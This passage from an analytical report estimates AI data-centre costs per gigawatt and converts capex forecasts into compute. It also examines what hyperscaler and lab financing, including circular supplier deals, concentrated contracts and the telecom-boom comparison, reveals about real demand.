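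In October BofA put the cost of data center capacity at $49 billion per gigawatt, with 78% going to IT, according to CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. That is close to its older estimate of $50 billion, quoted in World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* Lower estimates come from S&P Global Ratings, in S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), and from Bloomberg, in a scenario for a site in Abilene, Texas, reported by Exame. Nvidia's estimate is much higher, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares it with an earlier Bernstein estimate of $35 billion.

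| Estimate | $ billion per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings, September 2025 | 25–30 | A data centre that runs finished models; leaves out custom chips |
| Bloomberg, October 2026 | about 30 | A hypothetical 1-gigawatt site in Abilene |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | 34.6–39.5 | Site power; varies by type of chip |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | 44 | Server power |
| Anthropic's loans, 2026 | about 45 | Debt only |
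| BofA, October 2026 | 49 | 57 for neoclouds |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 50–60 | Probably includes future, more expensive chips |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the figures are all measured against the same kind of power. Bernstein assumes that a site draws 1.15 times its IT power. Bernstein's estimate of $39.5 billion per gigawatt of site power for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is therefore equivalent to $45.4 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost exactly the figure from the loans. The 17 to 19 gigawatts in the 2027 example are therefore best read as IT power. The sites would need 20 to 22 gigawatts from the grid or their own generators using Bernstein's ratio, and up to 25 using Epoch's.

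The S&P estimate's age explains some of the rest, since it predates the jump in memory prices and the arrival of Rubin. The most sensible range for 2027 is $45–50 billion, and the missing developers' money suggests the true figure is more likely to be above it than below.

### From gigawatts to calculations per second

Data centres hold chips in racks, or cabinets, and the newest systems treat a whole rack as one computer. Bernstein's figures allow a count of accelerators per gigawatt of site power:

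| System | Cost of one | Accelerators in each | Systems per gigawatt | Accelerators per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | $4.13 million | 72 | about 5,800 | about 415,000 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | $7.52 million | 72 | 3,557 | 256,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $2.69 million | 64 | 9,783 | 626,000 |

The GB200 row is inferred from its total cost of $36.5 billion per gigawatt, assuming that $12.7 billion of that goes to buildings, power and cooling, as in the other two rows.

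A TPU system costs little more than a third as much as a Rubin rack, yet the two cost almost the same per gigawatt, $39.0 billion and $39.5 billion, because the TPU system uses so much less power that a gigawatt site needs nearly three times as many. Cheaper chips therefore don't necessarily make a cheaper data centre. The chips also do different amounts of work per watt, so sites with the same cost per gigawatt can differ in computing capacity.

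The last step is to account for the speed of each chip. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 10^15 calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and each GPU in a GB200 system is about 2.5 times as fast. A gigawatt of GB200 systems therefore matches about 1 million H100s, or 10^21 calculations a second.

Later chips should deliver more compute per gigawatt. Epoch AI's study of 500 AI supercomputers found that performance per chip improved 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Rubin comes roughly two years after GB200, so on that trend each Rubin GPU would be about 2.6 times as fast as a GB200 GPU, and a gigawatt of them would equal about 1.6 million H100s. The hyperscalers' 20 to 22 gigawatts of site power in 2027 would then add the equivalent of 21 to 37 million H100s, depending on the mix of chips. Epoch estimates that about 20 million had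 been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so five companies could add at least that much in a single year.

Nvidia's sales are a poor substitute for this calculation. Its revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion in the June quarter, or 26.8 cents for each dollar of their capex, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier (Chen 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*). Google and Amazon are expanding production of their own chips, so some of the 6.4-cent difference probably bought accelerators that Nvidia didn't make, and the decline doesn't necessarily mean that each dollar is buying less compute.

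### Whether the world can supply that much

Power looks like the tightest physical limit. Bernstein expects the United States to add about 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 and 26 gigawatts in 2027. Goldman's figures place about 69% of hyperscalers' AI investment in the country. At that share, the 2027 example needs 14 to 15.5 gigawatts of American site power, or up to 60% of what Bernstein expects to open, which is plausible. If delays held the country to 18 gigawatts again, the hyperscalers would need about 80% of it, leaving little for the neoclouds and other developers. newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*, a Greek report on the bank's September forecast, also lists shortages of power, skilled workers and memory among the possible limits.

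Chip supply looks looser, though the sources disagree about how loose. Bernstein estimates that the accelerators shipped in 2025 will need 27 gigawatts of power, rising to 35.5 for those shipped in 2026 and 43.3 for those shipped in 2027. The hyperscalers would take about half of the 2027 total. These estimates already reflect any shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, because accelerators can't ship without it.

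Bernstein's shipment estimates may be too high. The research firm TrendForce expects AI server revenue of about $479 billion in 2026 and nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). At Bernstein's prices of roughly $24–27 billion of equipment per gigawatt, that would buy 18 to 20 gigawatts in 2026 and about 34 in 2027, though TrendForce may leave out some equipment that Bernstein includes. Even on the lower count, hyperscalers would need less than two thirds of the world's AI servers in 2027, so server supply is not an obvious bottleneck.

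Memory is harder to check, because Moody's finds that suppliers have already sold almost all the memory for AI systems through 2028. At Bernstein's component prices, a gigawatt of Rubin systems contains about $6.4 billion of memory, so 20 to 22 gigawatts would need $130–140 billion. Buyers who have reserved their supply can build as planned. A company that decided in 2027 to build more would have to outbid other buyers, which would probably raise prices and add little memory.

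In May, Morgan Stanley analysts expected Google to add about 7 gigawatts in 2027, Amazon and Microsoft about 5 each, and Meta about 4, roughly 20 in all, according to Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*. That matches the 20 to 22 gigawatts of site power estimated here, although Morgan Stanley's total leaves out Oracle. The analysts probably started from capex too, so the two estimates could share the same errors.

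### Dearer memory and better chips

Two changes pull in opposite directions. Higher prices make spending grow faster than compute, while better chips give more compute for each dollar.

TrendForce's revisions in 2026 show the first effect. In August it expected the nine largest cloud companies to spend about $887 billion in 2026, with shipments of AI servers rising nearly 31% (Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026)). By October it had raised the spending forecast to $957 billion and the growth in shipments to 32.2%. Forecast spending therefore rose 8%, while implied server shipments rose about 1%. TrendForce links the change to more expensive systems, component shortages, and suppliers asking for advance payments. These payments can count as spending long before they produce any compute.

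TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise more than 90% in 2027 and shipments almost 36%, so the average server would bring in about 41% more. Inflation explains only part of that increase, because a typical server in 2027 will also be larger and have faster chips. Shipment counts don't capture those changes.

Nvidia's new racks cost more because of both higher component prices and additional hardware. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs a hyperscaler about $7.8 million, up from about $4 million for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Memory accounts for about $2 million of the new price, more than five times as much as before, and for around 40% of the increase. Part of the rise in memory cost comes from a higher price per gigabyte, but the new rack also holds 54 terabytes of CPU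 memory, three times as much as a GB200 rack, and far more storage.

At some companies, growth still comes mostly from higher volume. The server maker Dell said its AI server revenue doubled in the quarter to July, mainly because it sold more machines and, to a lesser extent, because prices rose.

Whether an increase in spending guidance means more compute depends on its cause. This summer, Amazon raised its 2026 plan from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the increase to memory costs. Alphabet raised its range by $15 billion mainly because capacity was arriving faster, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*. Converting both increases at $45 billion a gigawatt would have been roughly right for Alphabet, but Amazon's extra $20 billion probably bought no extra compute.

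Analysts' estimates of memory prices also change quickly. Bernstein recently cut its cost estimate for a Rubin rack by 17%, from $9.10 million to $7.52 million. It lowered its assumed price for high-bandwidth memory, the type that sits beside the processor, from $48 a gigabyte to $30.60, but raised its price for ordinary memory by 11%. It also assumed less storage and stopped counting some external storage. Using the old rack cost would add $5.6 billion to the cost of each gigawatt, so one round of revisions changed the capacity that a fixed budget buys by about 14%. By the same arithmetic, doubling memory prices from Bernstein's current assumptions would add about 16% to the cost of a gigawatt.

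So far, better chips have more than made up for this. Including its share of the building, a Rubin GPU costs about $154,000, against $88,000 for one in a GB200 system, so the Rubin has to be 1.75 times as fast to give the same compute per dollar. If it is 2.6 times as fast, as the trend suggests, compute per dollar rises by almost half over two years, or about 20% a year. Forecast capex growth of 50% a year would then imply that compute purchases grow about 80% a year.

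Installed compute grows faster than power for the same reason. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for compute in a single data centre had doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year. The world's total is probably growing more slowly, because companies are concentrating chips in their largest sites. If the stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and grows by the shipments above, converted at 1 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, it roughly doubles in 2027. This estimate is rough because the two counts of 2026 shipments differ by nearly a factor of two.

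### From money raised to compute running

Much of a year's capex adds capacity only in later years. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that at least half of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Meta's 2026 capex would add capacity in 2027 or later, because they were buying land, power equipment and memory early. Its estimate for Google was only about 10%. Together with the companies' current guidance, these estimates imply that about 39% of the four companies' combined 2026 capex won't add capacity until 2027 or later.

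The delay lowers the 2027 forecast because some of that year's new capacity comes from the previous year's smaller budget. If the same 39% slips each year, the spending that produces compute in 2027 is 39% of 2026's $583 billion plus 61% of 2027's $872 billion, or $759 billion. If 75% of that is for AI, it buys 15 to 17 gigawatts of IT power, two fewer than the simple calculation. Goldman's higher AI shares would raise the forecast back to the original 17 to 19, because the simple calculation's two errors, ignoring the delay and using a lower AI share, happen to cancel.

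For single deals, the delay depends on what the money buys:

| Money or contract | When agreed | When equipment or buildings arrive | When compute can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for Anthropic's TPU systems | 2026 | About 16 stages, into the autumn of 2027 | Probably one or two quarters after each stage |
| Loans for the five Fluidstack sites | Before construction | As each building is finished | About one to three and a half years after work starts, if they resemble other large sites |
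| Bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus | October 2025 | Construction through 2028 | Early 2028 on Epoch AI's forecast; Meta's leases start in 2029 |
| Debt for Meta's El Paso campus | July 2026 | Under construction | From 2028 |
| Oracle's signed leases | By mid-2026 | When landlords deliver | Leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029 |

The TPU loan is the quickest because the chips are already in production. If the stages are equal, each one releases about $2.2 billion. At Bernstein's price for a seventh-generation TPU system, that buys about 800 systems, which contain about 51,000 chips and draw about 64 megawatts. A forecaster can add the compute in steps of about 64 megawatts and check each step against the building that has to house it.

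Construction loans lead to working compute later and less predictably. At the large American sites that Epoch's data hub tracks, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of site power ranged from one year, which the AI lab xAI projected for its Colossus 2 site, to 3.6 years. The Fluidstack sites are smaller, between 168 and 430 megawatts, so they may take less time. But investors lent the money before construction began, and a late grid connection could delay any of the sites.

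Late deliveries can leave recorded capex below plan. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft recorded $45.2 billion of capex against a plan of $50 billion after suppliers that rent out GPUs delivered late. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which both supply Microsoft, fell about 5% in after-hours trading.

Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by about as much as the quarter's shortfall, so it doesn't expect to catch up by December. At $45 billion a gigawatt, the shortfall is about 0.1 gigawatts, which is small beside the industry's total, but it came from one customer in one quarter.

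The provider may have bought the GPUs months earlier and already recorded them in its own capex. A forecaster who adds up capex would then count the chips on time, but the compute would reach Microsoft's customers up to three quarters late. For forecasting a particular quarter, the landlord's delivery date is therefore a better guide than the date the chips were paid for.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the faster spending she expects in the first half of 2027 to more GPUs, delayed deliveries, and more central processors with higher memory and storage costs. Only some of that increase will be new compute, because higher memory costs add no capacity and forecasters had already counted the late deliveries in 2026.

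### Replacing old chips

A growing part of each year's chip budget will go to replacing older accelerators. Companies usually retire an accelerator before it fails, once a newer one can do enough more work with the same power and space to justify its price.

Companies spread a chip's cost over its expected life in their accounts. Bernstein lists six years for Google's servers, five for Amazon's, four to five for Meta's and two to six for Microsoft's. Investors such as Michael Burry argue that three or four years would be more realistic. FactSet thinks the market supports the longer lives for now, because rental rates and second-hand prices are holding up for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago. But it attributes part of that strength to today's compute shortage, so a glut could shorten those lives quickly.

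A data centre's yearly cost depends heavily on how long its equipment lasts. Epoch AI modelled a data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power and put its total yearly cost, including electricity and the cost of capital, at about $8.5 billion. The cost rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. By Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin systems costs $26.8 billion, so replacement alone costs about $4.5 billion a year if the systems are replaced every six years. That is more than three times the $1.3 billion a year that Bernstein estimates for electricity.

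Replacement still takes little of the hyperscalers' capex. In 2022 they spent about $68 billion on processors and servers, by FactSet's share and Vanguard's total. Replacing all of it in 2027 at the original price would take about 6% of that year's capex. By 2030 the equipment coming up for replacement will be from the boom years. Vanguard's consensus figures put capex that year at about $1.2 trillion, which gives these shares:

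| Life of the equipment | Bought in | Cost at the time, $ billion | Share of 2030 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2025 | about 190 | 16% |
| Four years | 2026 | about 380 | 32% |
| Three years | 2027 | about 660 | 55% |

The first two costs are FactSet's estimates, and the third assumes that servers remain 60% of a $1.1 trillion budget.

If equipment lasts three years, more than half of the spending in 2030 would go to replacement, leaving about $540 billion for new capacity, compared with about $1 trillion if it lasts five years. Goldman expects capex growth to slow from 54% in 2027 to 12% in 2028. At that rate, rising replacement costs could absorb most of each year's increase in spending. The gigawatts added each year could then stop growing even while total capex kept reaching new highs.

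Compute would keep growing, because a replacement chip is faster than the one it replaces. If chip performance follows its trend, swapping GB200 systems for Rubin would raise a site's compute by nearly 60% without using more power. Companies that are short of power therefore have a reason to replace chips early, while a shortage of compute is a reason to keep old chips running. A forecast of gigawatts should exclude replacement spending, but a forecast of compute should include it and subtract the compute of the retired chips.

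## Judging what the financing says about demand for compute

A forecast in gigawatts estimates how much compute companies will install, but users may not want that much at a price that covers its cost. Financing data are only indirect evidence of this demand, because companies and lenders commit money before anyone uses the compute. A completed loan shows that the borrower and lender expected someone to repay it.

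How much a forecaster can learn about demand for compute from a loan depends on where the repayments come from. Meta can repay its bondholders from advertising revenue even if its data centres are half empty, so the price of those bonds is weak evidence about demand. The B notes that finance Anthropic's chips have no backstop, so their holders depend on Anthropic's payments and the chips' resale value. CoreWeave's unsecured lenders depend on its chip rental business. A forecaster can learn more about the market's view of demand from debt like Anthropic's B notes and CoreWeave's unsecured loans, though it is a small part of the total.

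In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer companies' expectations from their spending. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and may spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter reason that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, and calculate how large a future productivity boom would have to be to explain the investment. The result shows what the companies must believe if they are acting sensibly, but not whether they are right. They could be wrong because suppliers are funding their own customers, rivals are building to protect their positions, or many contracts depend on the same few buyers.

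### Following a dollar from chip maker to customer and back

Nvidia said in October 2026 that it would buy $3 billion of Meta's shares, and AMD said it would buy $1 billion, according to Free Press Journal (2026). Suppose Nvidia pays Meta one dollar for shares and Meta spends that dollar on Nvidia's Rubin systems. Nvidia then records a dollar of revenue and still owns the shares. An analyst who looks only at Nvidia's sales would count that dollar as demand, even though Nvidia supplied it.

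This loop matters little for Meta. Free Press Journal puts the chip deals Meta signed in February at about $50 billion with Nvidia and $60 billion with AMD, so the suppliers' share purchases equal 6% of one deal and less than 2% of the other. Meta could have bought the chips without the suppliers' money. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that Meta's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was $96.9 billion, against capex of $83.0 billion, and that the suppliers were to pay the same price for the shares as everyone else.

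AMD did make a concession in its earlier deal with Meta, giving it a warrant in February to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first block becomes available when AMD has shipped 1 gigawatt of chips, and the rest as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain thresholds, and Meta must meet technical and commercial milestones, according to AMD (2026).

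At an illustrative price of $200 a share, the whole warrant would be worth $32 billion. If Meta bought $60 billion of chips, it would get back 53 cents in shares for every dollar it paid, or 32 cents if it bought $100 billion, the upper figure Fortune (2026) gave for the deal. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because their stake in the company shrinks.

Meta's demand for the chips is real, but at a much lower price than the invoice price. A forecaster who used the invoice price would overestimate how much Meta would buy without the warrant. OpenAI has a similar warrant for the same number of AMD shares.

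The buyer can also give the supplier a concession. IREN, a neocloud, gave Nvidia rights over 30 million of its shares, worth $793.4 million at the time, and added that amount to the recorded cost of the GPUs it bought from Nvidia. IREN therefore paid more for them than the invoice price.

Supplier financing matters more when the customer could not buy without it. Nvidia paid $2 billion for CoreWeave shares and promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of its computing capacity if no other customer wants it. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's web of AI bets* (2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria considers this weaker demand than a purchase by Microsoft, which serves OpenAI, whose customers are companies willing to pay.

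*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a loop in which a hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI lab, the lab spends the money on that hyperscaler's cloud, and the larger computing budget helps justify a higher valuation in the lab's next funding round. The hyperscaler gains cloud revenue and a more valuable stake without needing any new paying users.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends such investments by arguing that frontier labs are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get going. He may be right about what the labs need, but the investments still make the suppliers' revenue a poorer measure of what users want.

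### Counting only outside money

To avoid counting money that circulates within the industry as demand, forecasters can treat chip designers, cloud companies, neoclouds and labs as one group and count only money that comes from outside it. Suppose a lab spends $12 billion on cloud capacity in a year. It earns $5 billion from its customers and raises $4 billion from pension funds and $6 billion from the cloud company that sells it the capacity.

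The cloud company reports $12 billion of revenue. At most $5 billion of that can come from the lab's customers and at most $4 billion from the pension funds, so at least $3 billion is the cloud company's own money coming back. Only the customers' $5 billion is evidence that users want the compute today, while the pension funds' $4 billion is evidence that outside investors expect users to want it later.

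The same approach works for the deals above:

| Arrangement | Size | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD buy Meta shares | $4 billion, against about $110 billion of chip deals | Subtract it from the chip sales |
| AMD's warrant for Meta | Up to 160 million shares at $0.01 | Subtract the value of the shares as Meta earns them |
| Nvidia buys CoreWeave shares | $2 billion | Subtract it from CoreWeave's purchases of Nvidia chips |
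| Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity | Up to $6.3 billion | Subtract only what Nvidia pays, and treat any payment as a sign of weak demand |
| IREN's share rights for Nvidia | $793.4 million | Add it to the price IREN paid |

Published totals for the whole web of deals are less useful. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites totals of more than $800 billion and of $1.15 trillion, and points out that analysts and journalists reached them by adding up items of very different strength, from signed contracts to letters of intent, which may never lead to a purchase.

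A forecaster who subtracts supplier money from the financing total can remove the large deals but should assume that some smaller ones remain. Nvidia took part in 121 investment rounds in 2026, up from 13 in 2022, according to Dealroom figures in Free Press Journal, and BIS's *Progress and peril* warns that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly.

### A race that overshoots

Companies can build too much even when all their funding comes from outside. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models AI companies as rivals for a few dominant positions. Their combined investment advances the technology, but a few winners collect most of the revenue. Each company counts the market share it would gain by spending more but ignores what its rivals would lose, so together they spend more than the benefits to society justify.

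A textbook contest, much simpler than the BIS model, shows the mechanism. Five companies compete for a market worth $1,000 billion, and each company's share of the market equals its share of total spending. The table shows what one company earns for different choices:

| This company spends | Each of the other four spends | This company collects | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $100bn | $200bn | $100bn |
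| $160bn | $100bn | $286bn | $126bn |
| $160bn | $160bn | $200bn | $40bn |
| $100bn | $160bn | $135bn | $35bn |

All five companies would be best off if each spent $100 billion, but any one of them could then gain by spending more. Once each spends $160 billion, a company that cuts back alone loses. Total spending has then risen from $500 billion to $800 billion, but the market is no bigger. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) similarly describes the AI boom as a prisoner's dilemma in which heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm.

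Rungcharoenkitkul set the full model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand is less elastic (users buy little more when the price falls). Applied to $750 billion of capex, those ratios imply that $250 billion to $500 billion is excess. The calculation is illustrative because the $750 billion includes warehouses and other spending outside the AI race.

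Excess capacity in this sense can still be in use, because companies that have overbuilt can cut prices until users take it up, though they then earn poor returns. The size of the excess also depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google currently share 61% of the cloud market. If AI revenue stays divided among several firms, a firm loses less by falling behind and has less reason to overbuild.

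The race affects how companies raise money as well as how much they spend. In the model, companies borrow and take circular stakes to commit early, which makes a bust more likely. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell specialised chips at the same time, and prices fall further. Rungcharoenkitkul still accepts that potential demand for AI services is vast and could justify a large expansion, according to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*. He worries that every additional data centre raises the productivity gains that AI must deliver to pay for it.

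When supply is short, spending driven by competition between companies can look like demand for compute. BIS notes that companies sign long contracts to secure future supply when electricity and chips are scarce. Meta's purchase commitments for 2027 more than doubled between March and September, which may partly reflect fear of missing out on memory and power. That fear can be reasonable, since Carpinelli and colleagues point out that having too little capacity is also risky because a company may lose users to competitors.

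### A few customers behind many contracts

Large signed contracts persuade lenders to fund data centres, and many of these contracts come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The largest is OpenAI's reported agreement to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over five years, with 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Oracle's backlog, the value of contracts it has yet to fulfil, was $455 billion at the end of August 2025. If Oracle had included all of the OpenAI contract, it made up about two thirds of that backlog.

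Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion. Adding OpenAI's contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, brings its orders at the two companies to about $580 billion. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI could therefore pay in full only if its revenue grew several times over or investors kept covering the difference.

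Anthropic's suppliers and landlords have a similar exposure. Lenders have provided or promised about $113 billion for its chips and buildings: the first chip loan of $34.5 billion, $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack sites and the $63 billion deal that Broadcom announced in October. A forecaster should treat these seven separate financings as a single bet on Anthropic's revenue, because all of them would be in trouble at once if Anthropic stopped paying, though Broadcom and Google would absorb some of the losses.

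Suppliers carry this risk too. The Standard reports that two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Those customers may be server makers that buy for many end users, so the percentages don't show how much compute any one lab or hyperscaler wanted. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion linked to an OpenAI data centre, according to American media reports that The Standard cites. If OpenAI struggled, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on the guarantee at the same time.

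Demand can be real even when it is concentrated in one customer, since a lab can resell compute to thousands of businesses. But forecasters should look at a backlog both with and without its largest customer. Microsoft's would have been about $345 billion without OpenAI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) recommends judging each layer of the industry separately for a similar reason. It finds that the leading chip and cloud companies have large realised revenue to support their valuations, while privately held labs depend on more speculative assumptions.

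### The telecom boom as a test case

Between 1996 and 2001, American telecom companies also borrowed heavily to build for expected demand. Congress had opened the market to more competition, and carriers raced to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. By commonly cited counts, the industry invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, and laid more than 80 million miles of fibre. Estimates after the crash put the share of that fibre in use below 5%.

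Carriers and their investors often repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second. Demand grew quickly throughout the boom, but the carriers still built far too much. New equipment added to the excess capacity by sending many colours of light down a single fibre, so each strand could carry more traffic.

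Suppliers funded their customers then as well. Lucent, which made telecom equipment, had promised about $8 billion in customer financing by 2000. One of its borrowers, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. The industry's bond sales would have been a good predictor of construction but a very bad predictor of traffic.

The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Most of the fibre had never carried traffic, whereas Epoch AI estimates that 60% to 80% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were already running.

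The strongest builders also have far more cash than the new carriers, many of which had little income when they started to build. Even in the third quarter of 2026, the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft covered 87% of their cash capex. CoreWeave, whose own cash covers roughly 15% of its planned capex, is much more like the carriers.

An AI bust would also leave behind different assets than the dot-com bust did. Taipei Times (2026), in an opinion article, argues that the dot-com overinvestment was not wasted, because the fibre later carried broadband and server capacity that seemed excessive in 2001 was essential by 2005. Fibre lasts for decades, so it was still usable when demand grew. Chips that sat idle for four years would lose most of their value, and only the buildings and power connections would be likely to be reused. The same article says the dot-com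 bust never threatened the financial system because investors had funded the boom mainly with shares. That fairly describes internet start-ups, but the telecom carriers had large debts, as AI companies do now.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on lenders

The telecom carriers' traffic would have shown that they were overbuilding, if investors had compared its growth with the growth in capacity. AI has several comparable measures:

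| Check | Latest value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | Third quarter of 2026: Google Cloud more than doubled, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, the whole market 55% | Strong demand, partly from labs spending investors' money |
| Order backlog | Microsoft's stalled in the quarter to September | Weaker growth in new orders at one company |
| Chip rental prices | Up about 30% in 2026 by May | Demand ahead of supply in the spring |
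| Utilisation | 60–80% of AI chips running at the end of 2025 | Delays in installation, with no clear sign of a glut |
| AI labs' revenue | Anthropic: under $9 billion a year in November 2025, $47 billion by May 2026 | Very fast growth in what users pay |
| Resale of spare capacity | Meta reportedly planned it in July 2026 | Overcapacity at one company |

Rental prices are the best single check because they respond to both supply and demand. If companies install chips faster and rents hold steady, users are absorbing the new capacity. If rents fall sharply while most chips are running, owners are cutting prices to keep them in use. A rise in rents doesn't always mean stronger demand, because higher memory prices can also push rents up by making new chips more expensive. The May figure is seven months old, so a forecaster should update it before relying on it.

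Utilisation helps to separate these explanations, but companies seldom publish it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". Hood has an interest in defending Microsoft's spending, though the company had positive free cash flow and so was under less pressure than its rivals to justify it. Chips can also sit idle for lack of electricity, as Amazon's reportedly did in the summer, so low utilisation doesn't necessarily mean weak demand.

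Revenue and backlog need to be read separately, because revenue reflects capacity that customers are using now and bookings reflect what they have agreed to use later. In the September quarter, Azure's growth sped up while Microsoft's bookings shrank. One quarter of weak bookings may mean only that no lab signed a giant contract. Several in a row would be a serious warning, because the hyperscalers are building capacity for 2027 and 2028.

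Anthropic's revenue is the strongest evidence that users will pay. It rose more than fivefold in six months, faster than the world's compute could plausibly have grown. Some of its customers are start-ups that pay with investors' money, so part of that revenue could disappear if venture funding dried up.

Two contracts could provide unusually clean evidence of demand. Meta has promised to buy cloud capacity that other customers don't take, so a drop in the amount it has committed to buy would show that they wanted it. If Nvidia has to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity, that would be evidence of weak demand.

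### The payback condition

All of these checks concern whether demand is growing. Whether it is large enough depends on what the equipment has to earn:

> Yearly AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ asset life + running costs + cost of capital

The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require. For the $750 billion of capex that Goldman Sachs expected in 2026, the calculation below assumes a 10% return and equal yearly payments over the life of the assets. This is higher than the 7% to 7.5% that CoreWeave expects to pay on a loan secured on chips, because shareholders require more than secured lenders do. At $45–50 billion a gigawatt, $750 billion buys about 16 gigawatts. The calculation uses Bernstein's estimate of $1.3 billion a gigawatt for electricity.

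| $ billion a year | Six-year life | Four-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Capex ÷ asset life | 125 | 188 |
| Cost of capital | 47 | 49 |
| Electricity | 21 | 21 |
| Revenue needed | 193 | 258 |

These totals leave out staff, software and research, and they assume buildings wear out as fast as chips. If servers are 60% of the spending and the other 40% lasts 20 years, the revenue needed falls to between $160 billion and $198 billion. If three quarters of the capex is for AI, the revenue needed from AI is about $120–150 billion a year.

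That pays for one year of building, and each further year has to be paid for too. Spending was $380 billion in 2025 and is expected to be $750 billion in 2026, and the central forecast for 2027 is $1,150 billion. The three years add up to about three times the 2026 figure. Once all the equipment is running, probably in 2028, it would have to earn about $360–450 billion a year from AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was 10% to 13% of that.

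Revenue should be counted once, at the final customer. Anthropic pays Google and Amazon out of what its own users pay, so adding its revenue to their cloud revenue would make the industry look closer to breaking even than it is. Meta's AI revenue is easy to undercount, because most of its AI products are free. Their return appears as higher advertising revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the increase comes from AI.

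OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a gigawatt. The $160–198 billion cost range works out at $10–12.5 billion a gigawatt, so Oracle would cover these costs even if the chips lasted only four years. The margin would then be thin, and it depends on OpenAI paying for all five years.

Alphabet's actual results allow a rougher test. Its 2026 guidance is about $200 billion of capex, which by the same method requires $43–53 billion of revenue a year. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter, so its annualized revenue was at least $62 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase would cover the required revenue and leave $9–19 billion for staff and the cost of the TPU systems that Alphabet sells.

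But Google Search's growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is replacing Search. At the current size of the business, that slowdown means about $16 billion less revenue a year. If AI caused all of it, the net gain would be about $46 billion, which is within the range Alphabet needs and leaves little or nothing for its other costs.

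## Judging what the financing says about AI capability

Much of the compute that users pay for runs existing AI models, so it doesn't necessarily make models better. To predict how a new data centre will affect AI capability, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute the leading labs use for research and how much that compute improves their models. The evidence on how labs allocate compute improved a good deal in 2026, but the evidence on how much it improves AI models still rests on a few quantitative models and their assumptions.

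### Which chips make models better

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest labs were using at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
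| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the AI compute then running, depending on how long chips take to install.

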